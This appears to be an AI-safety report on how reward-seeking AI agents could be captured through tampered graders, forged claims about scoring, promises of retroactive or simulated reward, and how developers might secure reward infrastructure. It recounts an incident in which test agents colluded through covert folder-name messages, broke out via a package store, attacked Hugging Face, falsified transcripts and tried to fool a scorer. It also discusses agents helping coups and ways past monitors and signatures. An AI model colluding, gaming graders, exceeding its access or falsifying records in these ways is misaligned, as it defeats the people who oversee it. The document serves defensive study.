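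Reward-seeking is probably easier to detect than a secret loyalty. Redwood Research expects developers to see strong signs of misalignment in reward-seekers early on, even if they can't identify the exact motive. A secretly loyal AI has every reason to behave well until it gets a good opportunity to act, but an AI that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait, and getting caught afterwards may not deter it. Developers can also keep some of their most accurate checks out of training and use them to see whether the model has been cheating.

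But a developer who knows that its AIs seek reward still doesn't know whether anyone has captured them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, but an audit of reward-seeking AIs before capture would find none, because none would exist yet. Redwood Research also warns that a developer in a race may deploy an AI despite signs that it seeks reward, or train against those signs and end up with an AI whose motives are harder to detect.

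Reward-seeking agents are also much easier for a new controller to take over than secretly loyal ones. Suppose a head of security takes over the graders on Monday and has the company's agents lock out the board. If the board recovers the graders on Wednesday, the agents have reason to work for the board again. Agents secretly loyal to the head of security would keep serving that person, and a rival who seized the graders would have a much harder time redirecting them.

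This makes captured agents rather unreliable for a coup, since the plotter has to keep control of their reward throughout, and they may desert him as soon as he looks likely to lose it. He could reduce this risk by using them only briefly, to train successors that are secretly loyal to him. He would then need less skill to insert the secret loyalty himself, because the captured agents would supply some of it.

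### When a change of reward is legitimate

The same edit to a grader can be capture or ordinary management, depending on whether the person ordering it has the authority to do so. Many cases are easy to classify. A chief executive who tells her staff to reward shorter answers is doing her job. A government may legitimately require developers to train their models not to help with fraud. An executive who has agents rewarded for hiding documents from his board is capturing the agents, even if he runs the company, because his position doesn't entitle him to deceive the people who supervise him.

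It is harder to judge an order from someone who holds the right office and follows the right procedure. Wiblin lists elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances as a threat alongside military coups. Suppose a government uses AI agents to select tax returns for audit, and a minister with authority over the tax office orders the supplier to reward the agents for choosing opposition donors. Every signature on the order may be genuine. Davidson and colleagues treat AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders as a danger in itself, so they don't regard official control as sufficient protection.

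A useful test of whether an order is legitimate is whether the people entitled to overrule it, such as a board or a court, can find out about it and reverse it. This is more useful than asking only whether the order is secret, since developers have good reasons to keep test questions secret. The executive's order fails this test, and so does the minister's if the courts can't see the new grading rule. The test is imperfect, because an emergency order might be legitimate even if nobody can review it for a week, and a parliament that the leader already controls might approve anything. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments establish principles for their own use of advanced AI, which would at least give officials and suppliers something to compare an order with.

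An agent that cares only about reward would ignore all this. If other agents side with the grader over the leadership, as the late o3 checkpoint usually did, an engineer who changes the graders will have more influence over them than a chief executive who sends a memo. To regain control, the executive would have to get the graders changed back.

### Why an attacker might not retrain or steal the model

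Someone who can change an agent's scores can often do more harm in other ways. With access to the training code, they could train in whatever behaviour they want, and with a copy of the weights they could run the model themselves. In such cases, capture would add little to the dangers a developer already faces.

This objection is largely right for people with that much access. Further training isn't very difficult for someone who has the weights. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs with one pass over about 20 million tokens, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. An attacker could install a behaviour in a similar way and would not have to keep rewarding the model for it.

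Capture may need less time, skill or access than retraining a model or stealing its weights. A retrained model has no effect until someone deploys it, but an agent can act on a claim about its reward as soon as it reads the claim. Writing such a claim takes no knowledge of machine learning. A captor may need access only to one grader or to something the agent reads. The captured agent also keeps its access to the company's systems, which a stolen copy would lack. If this is right, the people to worry about most are those who can edit a rubric or an agent's instructions but can't access the weights.

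The experiments that put claims about graders in the prompt give some support to the points about time and access, because the claims changed models' behaviour without retraining. But the models were only choosing between coding styles, and the choice had few consequences.

The point about skill is weaker than it looks because a captor might have to prompt the agent to think about its grader's preferences, as Højmark and colleagues did, without arousing suspicion. Their experiments also don't show whether an agent would seriously harm its developer for an outsider's reward, or keep working for that outsider through a long task. Redwood Research describes its analysis of these risks as speculative. A direct test would give one group the means to retrain an agent and another only the means to make claims about its reward, then compare how long each took to get the same disloyal act.

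## Other AI systems and promises of later reward

Some AI systems can already influence reward from inside the training process. A language model that grades written work against a rubric issues the scores that train another model, and a coding agent that maintains the training software can change how scores turn into updates. Either could capture a reward-seeking agent without promising it anything. An AI without such access can only promise later reward, or rely on the agent suspecting that it is in a simulation that rewards different behaviour.

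### AIs that already control scores

Suppose a judge scores eight reports that all deserve 0.7, but adds 0.02 to the four that recommend a particular supplier. The group formula divides by the spread of the scores, so those four reports get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1, just as they would if the judge had scored them 1 and 0. Real reports differ in quality, which would hide most of the bias within any one group, but over thousands of groups the bias would still push the model towards recommending the supplier.

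A judge usually sees one report at a time and remembers nothing afterwards, so it would struggle to carry out a plan over a whole training run. It may still influence training consistently without a plan, because every copy of the judge has the same weights and will tend to have the same biases. This consistency also makes the biases easier for the developer to detect, since people can rescore a sample of reports and look for a pattern in the differences.

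A judge that cares only about its own reward has no obvious reason to favour anyone, since nothing the other model does later will raise the judge's score. An AI with a goal that extends beyond its current task is more likely to capture reward-seeking agents. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith worries about AIs that put vulnerabilities into their developer's code long before they can escape, so that they can use them later. Such an AI could also leave itself a way to change scores.

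AIs will have more of this access if they do more of the developer's research. In *Without specific countermeasures* (Cold Takes, 2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that uses many copies of one model for research, including research on the software that trains AI. Magma's staff soon lose track of individual decisions and base rewards on crude results, such as whether profits are rising. If Magma still wanted scores for individual decisions, other AIs would probably have to provide them. Carlsmith warns in a later essay that AI overseers may side with the AIs they oversee, and a promised reward might sway some overseers.

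### Scores that can change later

An AI that controls no scores can still promise to raise an agent's score after taking power. Developers may keep the text and score of an attempt long after the training update that used them, so whoever ends up with those files could change a 0 to a 1, or train on the old attempt again with the new score. Reward assigned long after the action is called retroactive reward. The AI could also threaten to lower the scores of agents that refuse to help.

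Whether an agent cares about a promise of later reward depends on which score it wants to be high. Suppose the calendar agent submits its patch on Tuesday and the trainer reads the score on Wednesday. If the agent wants a high score when the trainer reads it, nothing that happens in 2035 can affect whether it gets what it wants. If it wants the final recorded score to be high, a change at any later date could matter. Training can't distinguish these two motives as long as nobody changes old scores.

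Developers may have good reasons to change scores they have already given. When Magma's engineers catch Alex doing something seriously wrong, they search its past actions for similar ones and give them large negative rewards. Alex then scores best by avoiding anything that people could plausibly punish later. But Cotra points out that a coup would still earn Alex a higher score if it stopped the engineers from changing its scores before they understood what was happening. If Alex cares about the final number stored on Magma's computers, it has a reason to seize those computers, edit the number and defend it. An agent trained this way has also learned that its first score isn't final, so another AI's promise to revise the score may seem plausible.

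Carlsmith advises caution about editing rewards retroactively, because this could accidentally "extend the episode". An agent that wants a stored number never to change has a reason to hold on to power indefinitely, even if its original task took ten minutes.

*Scheming AIs* uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actively pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to anything that happens after 1 July, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. The model might still come to care about later events. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time and score just as well.

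The period can also be longer than the developers intend. *Scheming AIs* describes a game in which, each day, an agent can take a reward of 1 or leave 10 for the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes the group formula, taught agents to take the 1. Krueger and colleagues (2020) set another method, Q-learning, to ignore rewards on later days, but found that it still sometimes taught agents to leave the 10. Two of the five agents whose results they plotted left the 10 almost 90% of the time.

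An agent that discounts reward by 1% a day values a reward of 1 in ten years at about $10^{-16}$. But training applies the discount factor to steps within an episode, not to the years before someone edits the recorded score. If the agent treats the edited score as the score for the original work, it may not discount it at all.

Redwood Research suggests, speculatively, that agents without a closing date might behave much like schemers, because they would expect future AIs to take over and reward those that had helped. An agent would still need to believe several things before it acted on such an expectation. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the takeover succeeds, a 60% chance that the winner then pays, and an 80% chance that its own record survives. Its credence in being paid is

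$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.144$$

That is far below the 0.50 at which the agent would give up the moderate task from the earlier examples, but it is enough to meet the 0.10 threshold for the small extra request. A promise of retroactive reward is therefore more likely to persuade the agent to do small favours than to rebel openly, unless it thinks a takeover is almost certain.

Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether a model believes its score becomes final at some point. One copy of the model would learn that scores become final after a day, and the other that the developer may revise them for years. If only the second copy took future graders into account while working, its episodes would have no fixed end.

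### Offers from a simulation

Even an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes might respond to a future AI's incentives if it thought it was already in a simulation run by that AI. *Scheming AIs* describes a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over and then run many simulations of the period before the takeover. In these simulations, they promptly reward AIs that help with a takeover and punish those that don't. They do this to influence the few real AIs that were in a position to help or hinder the actual takeover. A real AI that can't rule out being in a simulation might therefore help, and it could infer the incentive without anyone contacting it.

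The idea that simulators could steer an AI in this way is older than current language models. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that something similar could affect the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs get more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the argument. Some short programs describe whole universes, because simple rules can produce complex results, as in Conway's Game of Life. Some of those universes probably contain agents with preferences. If these agents realise that somebody is using the universal prior to make decisions, they have a reason to alter its predictions by changing what their simulations output.

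Christiano conceded in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* that his original post was unclear, and retold the argument as a story about a civilisation that spreads through its universe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* is by a writer who does not accept the argument and says it never made sense to them, despite years of follow-up discussion.

Bostrom's term "anthropic capture" describes a related danger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies it to an AI that predicts what its cameras or other data sources will show next. If the AI believes that a future superintelligence is simulating its data, it may predict that the world is about to change in whatever way the simulator chooses. The simulator could then get the AI to output almost any prediction. With a reward-seeking agent, the simulator would influence the reward the agent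 expects.

A simple case shows how much credence this takes. Let a simulation pay 1 for the act that the simulators want and 0 for honest work. Reality pays 0 for the act and 0.8 for honest work. If the agent's credence in being simulated is $s$, the act is worth $s$ and honest work is worth $0.8(1-s)$. The agent switches when

$$s > \frac{0.8}{1.8} \approx 0.44$$

More generally, if honest work earns a reward of $h$ in reality and the act earns $w$ in a simulation, the threshold is $h/(h+w)$. Rewarding honest work well protects the developer less here than it did against an ordinary offer, because honest work earns nothing in the simulation. Even if honest work always earned the full reward of 1, the threshold would only rise to 0.50. If the agent believes that simulators can give a reward of 1,000, the threshold falls below 0.001.

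How an agent would arrive at a credence of 0.44 is controversial. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that AIs will take over and run $N$ simulations that it couldn't distinguish from its own situation. Under the self-indication assumption, it gives extra weight to worlds that contain more copies of itself, in proportion to their number. Its credence in being simulated is then

$$s = \frac{0.1N}{1+0.1N}$$

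Nine simulations are enough to push this above 0.44, and a thousand bring it to 0.99. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of a takeover stays at 10% and the agent treats itself as a random copy in whichever world it is in. Then

$$s = \frac{0.1N}{N+1}$$

This never reaches 0.1, however many simulations there are. The same agent with the same evidence could therefore be easy to capture or immune to capture, depending on an unsettled philosophical question.

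Carlsmith calls the scenario highly speculative. Besides these assumptions, it requires the agent to conclude that its simulators are misaligned AIs that have taken over, not humans or somebody else. He doesn't regard it as central to his concern about scheming.

### Whether the promiser would pay

An AI that has taken over no longer needs the agents that helped it, so it gains nothing by giving them the reward it promised. This problem is known as Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he pays on arrival. The man has every reason to promise, but once he is in town he gains nothing by paying, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. Here, the helper is the driver and the AI that wants power is the stranded man.

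Training may produce AIs that don't give the rewards they promised for earlier help. Redwood Research says that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents that follow causal decision theory, meaning they consider only what their actions will cause. Rewarding help that has already been given can't cause that help. Carlsmith gives a similar account, though he is somewhat unsure of the details. As he understands it, many training methods strengthen actions that raised the reward within an episode, but not the earlier choices that put the agent in a high-reward episode.

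The usual reply is that an AI in full control of a reward system could reward a helper by changing one number. Redwood Research argues that the AI would do so even if it cared only slightly about its helpers, or had a rough habit of doing large favours when they take little effort. This is a good reply for retroactive scores, but it makes the reward plausible rather than certain, because a helper still has to guess at the character of an AI that has just betrayed its developer.

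The reward also has to go to the agents that helped. If the winner gives every AI the maximum reward, no individual AI gains by helping, so each would do better to avoid the risk of getting caught. Redwood Research raises this problem for collusion between actions within one episode, and it applies equally to separate agents. The winner could reward each agent in proportion to its contribution, but it might badly misjudge those contributions. An agent that helped in a small way years ago has particular reason to doubt that anyone noticed.

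The same difficulty is worse for simulated offers. By the time the simulators are in power, the real agents have already acted, so running simulations can't cause any of them to help. The simulators would run them only if they had committed to it beforehand, or if they reasoned that past AIs had predicted what they would do. Simulating thousands of AIs and their surroundings also takes far more resources than editing a score, so mild gratitude might not be enough to motivate it.

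### Rival promises

An agent that takes promises of later reward seriously has to consider more than one. A different AI might take over and reward agents that had resisted the first AI. Humans might stay in control and reward honesty. If the agent has no idea which of these is more likely, the promises cancel out and it acts on its ordinary reward.

They cancel only as far as the agent considers them equally likely. Suppose some simulators pay 1 for the act and others pay 1 for honest work, and the agent's credences in these are $s_1$ and $s_2$. With reality paying 0.8 for honest work as before, the agent switches when

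$$s_1 - s_2 > 0.8\,(1 - s_1 - s_2)$$

With credences of 0.3 and 0.2, the difference is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.4, so the agent keeps working honestly. With 0.5 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.16, so it switches. The surer the agent is that it is in some kind of simulation, the smaller the lead in credence that one set of simulators needs to decide its behaviour.

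The agent has better evidence that its developer is simulating its situation than that anyone else is, because developers already test models in artificial situations, and some models suspect this. In nearly all of these tests, helping with a takeover would count against the model. An agent that sees an apparent chance to help a future ruler should therefore give more weight to the possibility that its developer is watching than to the possibility that a superintelligence is. This is probably the strongest practical objection to simulated offers, though it makes the agent more suspicious rather than more loyal.

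*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that may reason that it will do best, in expectation, by pursuing its goal without regard for the simulation hypothesis. This is sensible if the agent can't tell what its simulators want, but less so if one kind of simulator seems much more likely than the rest.

A developer can also make a counter-offer. Carlsmith discusses making an AI's best cooperative option more attractive by the AI's own standards. The developer has some advantages here, because it currently controls the records and can keep many small promises before asking the agent to trust a large one. But if reward is bounded, both sides can promise the maximum, and the agent will choose the promise it finds more credible. The agent would trust the developer's promise less as a takeover came to look more likely, which is when the developer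 would most need that trust.

### Whether training teaches agents to ignore such offers

An agent that acts on a simulated offer during real training loses reward. Suppose seven of eight attempts fix the calendar bug, but in the eighth the agent abandons the bug to please imagined simulators and scores 0. The eighth attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65, so training makes its reasoning considerably less likely. Over many episodes, this should favour agents that never consider such offers, or that consider them but keep working.

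This pressure exists only if the offers affect behaviour during training. The story concerns AIs that could influence a takeover, which an agent fixing a calendar program could not. Such an agent could reason that simulators would take an interest in it only at some critical moment, and work honestly until then, so the behaviour that needed correcting would never appear in training. Some training is also too lenient to remove every habit that slightly reduces reward, which Carlsmith describes as "slack".

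Conditioning agents are a special case because they always act as if they are in training. Everything they have learned suggests that their developer would be running that training, which should protect them from promises of later reward in ordinary work. This protection might fail during an actual takeover, when training by the developer would be hard to imagine and their best remaining guess would be that the winner was simulating them.

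Whether training encourages an agent to consider retroactive reward depends on how the developer handles old scores. If scores are final once the trainer has read them, an agent gains nothing in training by considering later changes. If engineers regularly revise old scores and train on the revised ones, they reward agents that anticipate the final revision. Developers can often avoid this by correcting bad behaviour in new episodes and leaving the old scores alone.

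### Deleting the records

If an old attempt is deleted, a future ruler can't change its score or train on its text again. Redwood Research suggests this for AIs that monitor other AIs. Developers could set up the monitoring software not to keep a record of each monitor's work, so that nobody could later use it to reward that monitor. They would lose little, because if a monitor makes a mistake, they can run it again on the same material and train on the new results.

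How much deletion helps depends on how the captor intends to pay.

| Source of the reward | How the agent gets paid | Effect of deleting records |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that grades work or maintains training code | Through the score used in the next update | None, because it pays before anyone deletes the record |
| An AI that promises to edit old scores | Through a change to the stored number | Removes the number it would change |
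| An AI that promises to train on old attempts | Through a new update from the stored text | Prevents an exact repeat, but not training on a reconstruction |
| Simulators | Within the simulation, soon after the act | None, because they don't need a record of what the real agent did |

In the third case, a powerful AI might recreate an old attempt by running the same model on similar material many times. Redwood Research says it is unclear how a monitor would weigh such more expensive incentives. A reconstruction would have no value to an agent that cares about the reward number from the original attempt, but it might satisfy one that wants its kind of behaviour strengthened.

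Deletion has drawbacks for other kinds of work. Developers need old attempts to investigate accidents, to find out whether a grader was biased, and to reward agents that turn out to have cooperated. A developer that deletes everything therefore weakens its own counter-offer as well as its rival's offer. Monitors are a good place to start because their work is easy to repeat, unlike a months-long research project.

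The agent also has to believe that the records are gone, and it may suspect that a backup exists. In the earlier example, its credence that it would be rewarded was 0.144, based on an 80% chance that its record would survive. If it learns of a deletion policy and lowers that chance to 20%, its credence falls to 0.036, and it would turn down even the small extra request. If it doesn't believe the policy, its credence stays at 0.144 and it still accepts the request.

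## Protecting the reward infrastructure

Deleting old attempts removes one way to reward an agent years later. A developer also has to protect the scores it uses now and whatever its agents read about those scores. The harm from a lapse depends on the model's goals.

Suppose an intruder changes the score for one failed calendar fix from 0 to 1. If the model doesn't seek reward, the false score reinforces one bad attempt in one update. Enough of these edits would spoil the training run, but engineers who found them could restore an earlier copy of the weights. A reward-seeking model, however, could conclude that its graders now accept broken fixes and start submitting them on tasks the intruder never touched.

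A false statement about scoring can change agents' behavior faster than tampering with stored scores, because agents can act on it without further training. They don't normally see stored scores while working. If a developer runs 10,000 copies of an agent from one shared set of instructions, and an intruder adds a line saying that the graders now give full marks for skipping security checks, every copy will read the line when it next starts work. The copies have the same weights, so if one follows the line, most of the others probably will too. A developer with reward-seeking agents therefore has to guard the text that describes the reward as carefully as the reward itself.

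### Five properties to protect

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Scores change only through an approved process | An engineer edits a stored 0 to a 1 |
| Authenticity | The trainer and the agent can tell who issued a score or a statement about scoring | A stranger's file in a code repository passes for a notice from the graders |
| Secrecy | Agents and outsiders can't see details of the grading that would help them cheat | An agent reads the hidden tests and writes code that passes only those |
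| Availability | Graders return a score for every valid attempt | An attacker overloads the graders during a training run |
| A record of changes | The developer can find out who changed what, and when | Six engineers share one account, and one of them rewrites a rubric |

A loss of availability can change what a model learns without altering any score, because trainers often leave out attempts they couldn't score. Suppose an attacker crashes the grader just as it reaches the two working fixes among eight attempts at the calendar bug. The six remaining attempts all failed and scored 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from having solved the problem twice.

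Secrecy about grading can conflict with honesty toward the agent. A developer who wants an agent to trust its descriptions of the reward has to tell the agent something true about grading. The developer can describe the aim, for example that a patch must fix the bug without breaking other features, while keeping the individual tests secret. If the developer says nothing, the agent has to guess how the grader works and may guess wrong.

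### How this differs from protecting the weights

Security work on advanced AI has concentrated on theft of the weights, the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Theft is mainly a problem of secrecy, because a thief only has to read the weights to do the damage, whereas the main danger with reward scores is that someone will tamper with them.

Limiting outgoing traffic helps protect a model's weights, but it doesn't protect the reward signal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying the model takes about 18 and a half days, which gives the security team time to notice. Changing a score takes a few bytes and sends nothing out of the building, so alarms that look for large transfers won't catch it.

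Recovery differs too, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, but a developer that discovers false scores can remove them and retrain. It needs to know which scores are false, so good records matter more here than they do for weights. But retraining can't undo what a captured agent has already done.

Strict control over who can enter the training systems protects both the model weights and the reward infrastructure. But a developer could guard its weights very well and still let dozens of people edit its reward rubrics.

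### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators both published reports in August. The incident is the best evidence so far of how much effort AI agents may put into understanding and defeating a scoring system, although it wasn't a case of capture.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. An agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the software's defences. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model across many attempts.

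OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all use Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. On 8 July they began leaving each other messages in its folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

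The agents already had the flags by then. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They didn't rely on it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of their actions, and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set it up, so the flags would have passed.

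The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find data there from other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this, rather than stealing answers, seems to have been their main motive, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. METR's account seems more likely, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were sure that their tasks were impossible. But METR's investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

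Neither account describes an outsider directing the agents. OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to solve the test, and METR traces the attack to projects the agents had started themselves. The incident still matters for capture because a public document gave the agents a false belief about their grader, and that belief shaped what hundreds of them did. The document wasn't meant to mislead anyone, but an attacker could mislead agents deliberately in the same way.

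The agents had motives besides their own reward. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others information, and METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Other agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little left to lose. One recruiter told an agent that helping would not lower its score, because the agent had already seen a flag it shouldn't have. Honest work was worth almost nothing to that agent, so even a weak motive could be enough to push it past the switching threshold.

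### What each safeguard leaves open

Separating access is the most basic safeguard. The people who write graders shouldn't be able to edit stored scores, and a program that reads scores shouldn't be able to change them. Before the July attack, many of OpenAI's research programs used the same Artifactory credential. In June, agents found a flaw that let them turn it into administrator access. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new research work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that people keep even when they don't need it. But someone still has to administer the accounts, and a grader's author can do harm without exceeding their permissions.

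A developer can require a second reviewer to approve each change to a grader. If each reviewer misses a disguised change 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both reviewers trust the author's explanation of the change, the chance stays close to 30%. Even errors that nobody is hiding can go unnoticed, as the fault in Anthropic's reward code did through three models.

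Signed scores protect a score after the grader has issued it. The grader uses a secret key $k$ to compute a short tag:

$$t = \text{MAC}_k(\text{attempt}, \text{patch}, \text{score})$$

The grader can send each score with a message authentication code, a tag computed from the score, the attempt's identity and a secret key. The trainer, which also has the key, recomputes the tag before using the score. If someone has changed a 0 to a 1 in the data buffer, the tags won't match. Including the attempt's identity stops an intruder from copying a 1 and its tag from a good attempt to a bad one. An intruder who takes over the trainer could steal the key, so a safer version has the grader sign scores with a key that only it holds and gives the trainer a second key that can only check signatures.

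This protection fails if anyone can work out the key. ExploitGym generated its flags with a code of this kind, and the agents reverse-engineered it. One agent extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched the one they had calculated from the default seed, a starting value that nobody had changed. A signature also doesn't show that a score is right, because a grader that is biased or that an agent has fooled will still sign its scores.

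Independent second graders can catch some of these errors. If an attacker has changed a fraction $c$ of the scores and the developer rescores $n$ attempts at random, the chance of finding at least one false score is

$$1 - (1-c)^n$$

If an attacker changes 1% of scores, a developer who rescores 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one changed score. If the attacker changes only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the developer would need to rescore about 3,000 attempts to get back to 95%.

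Innocent disagreements between graders make tampering harder to detect. In Yan and colleagues' test, 3% of known good patches received different verdicts when conditions changed. At that rate, 300 rescored attempts would produce about nine mismatches without any tampering, and an attacker who changed 1% of the scores would add only about three more. The developer would have to investigate every mismatch. A second grader that runs in the same conditions as the first would disagree with it less often, but would also be more likely to share its faults.

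Audits depend on accurate records, and the agents in the July incident tried to falsify theirs. They found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, though every case it saw was a small test. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This appears to conflict with METR's finding that the false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

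Storing transcripts where nobody can edit them would prevent later changes, but it would also preserve entries that were false from the start. Reading the records is also difficult. METR's team used roughly $400,000 worth of model access over six days at OpenAI, and its automated search still missed false entries by the agent that had started the main message board.

OpenAI also monitors its models as they work. According to Help Net Security, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It looks for things like data theft, destructive behaviour and unauthorised access, but a captured agent might steer a purchasing decision towards one supplier without doing any of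 these.

### Offers that never touch the system

All these safeguards protect real scores or the records of them, but an outsider can promise to reward an agent after some future change of power without tampering with either. A developer can filter incoming messages for explicit offers, but an offer can look like ordinary text. No message is needed if an agent works out for itself who might reward it later.

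Redwood Research suggests checking an AI's chain of thought for signs that it is considering rewards from anyone but the developer, then either rejecting that work or training against the reasoning. Rejecting the work is probably safer, since training could teach the AI to hide such reasoning. Redwood also considers making AIs that monitor other AIs overconfident that the developer will stay in control. Redwood would limit this mainly to monitors, because the false belief could make an AI worse at thinking about strategy. Misleading the monitors would also damage the developer's record of honesty if they found out.

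Another approach is satiation, which leaves the agent with little reason to want an outsider's offer. Redwood Research describes how a developer might do this. It first looks for a cheap payment, such as a high score, that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of getting whatever it most wants. It then gives the AI that payment after every task unless it catches the AI misbehaving. In the simplest case, where the AI wants nothing else, it should turn against the developer only if its chance of success is higher than

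$$0.99 \times (\text{its credence that the developer will pay})$$

If the AI is certain that the developer will pay, it would need to be more than 99% sure of success. If it thinks the developer is only 60% likely to pay, a 60% chance of success is enough. The payments therefore do little good unless the AI trusts the developer to keep making them.

Finding the right payment is difficult. Redwood's proposal describes two attempts at the procedure with Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 if it completed the task, and the donation was made. In the other, it refused to choose. These results are weak evidence about whether the model seeks reward, since it may have hidden a preference or had none. The approach can also backfire if the AI has more ambitious goals. An AI that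 was 90% concerned with rewards that are easy to provide and 10% with power might act almost entirely on its wish for power once it had the rewards.

A reputation for paying AIs also has a cost, because it makes impostors more believable. Suppose an agent receives an offer that appears to come from its developer, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is genuine. An impostor will never pay. If the developer keeps its promises 95% of the time, the agent's credence in being paid is

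$$0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.665$$

This is above 0.50, the level at which the agent would abandon the moderate task in the earlier examples. If the developer kept its promises only half the time, the credence would be 0.35 and the same forgery would fail.

Making impostors easier to recognise is a better defence than having the developer break its promises, which would lead the agent to ignore genuine offers too. If the developer sends every offer through a channel that nobody else can write to, and the agent knows this, the agent might give an offer from anywhere else a 5% chance of being genuine, so its credence in getting the promised reward would fall to about 0.05. A language model can't easily check a cryptographic signature by reading it, so ordinary software around the model would have to verify each message and mark the genuine ones. That software would need protecting as well.

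### Training that weakens the motive

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep training from creating a motive to seek reward. During training, the developer explicitly tells the model to exploit the grader. In the calendar example, the instructions might say to make the tests pass by any means, including cheating. A model that cheats is doing as its developer asked, so training can reward the cheating without teaching the model to defy its developer. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model starts real work.

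Redwood considers this promising, partly because no developer can remove every flaw from its graders. Unlike any of the security measures, it would protect against forged and promised reward as well as real reward. But it relies on the model behaving well once the instruction is gone. Redwood suggests mixing in a smaller amount of training without the instruction, using only the graders the developer trusts most. Those graders would have an unusually large influence on the model's motives, which would make them a more valuable target for an attacker.

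Inoculation prompting may also produce a worse motive than the one it prevents. It lets a model earn reward while keeping its existing aims intact, and Redwood warns that this could make the idea of protecting its goals from training, as a schemer would, very salient to the model. The method also works less well when a developer trains on real customer work. To use it properly, the developer would have to repeat each job with the extra instruction, but it can't repeat a job once the agent has sent the emails or paid the invoice.

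Redwood has also proposed that developers accept that some reward-seeking will arise and try to shape it. They would give the AI what Redwood calls a spillway motivation, a desire for reward that they can easily satisfy. The AI should believe its developer's descriptions of the reward, keep the same motives when it reflects on them, and ignore incentives from anyone else. If this worked, it would remove much of the danger of capture. But it could make reward-seeking more likely overall, and someone posing as the developer could still deceive an AI this trusting.

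### What developers say they do

OpenAI's plan after the July incident deals mostly with the danger that its own models will break out or cheat. Its security measures cover network access, isolation, testing and monitoring. The plan covers graders and rewards separately, under alignment training, where OpenAI says it will reduce behaviour that exploits their weaknesses. This training wouldn't stop an employee from changing a score, though OpenAI is also introducing consistent monitoring of who has access to what. OpenAI also intends to train cooperating agents to withstand manipulation through unverified channels. This bears directly on counterfeit reward, because a false claim about grading could easily arrive through such a channel.

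In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal rather than a standard it already meets.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines would protect parts of the reward infrastructure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they call for storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, reviewing training data for quality, and adjusting graders to penalise models that hack their test environments. Automated graders should also not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. OpenAI had already broken this rule by accident.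 *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the error.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. This is a stronger check than asking two engineers to approve a change, but it applies to a whole training run, and someone could alter a rubric after the managers have approved it. Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, including grading. If a judge turned out to favour one supplier, the developer could then find the scores it gave and the models trained on them.

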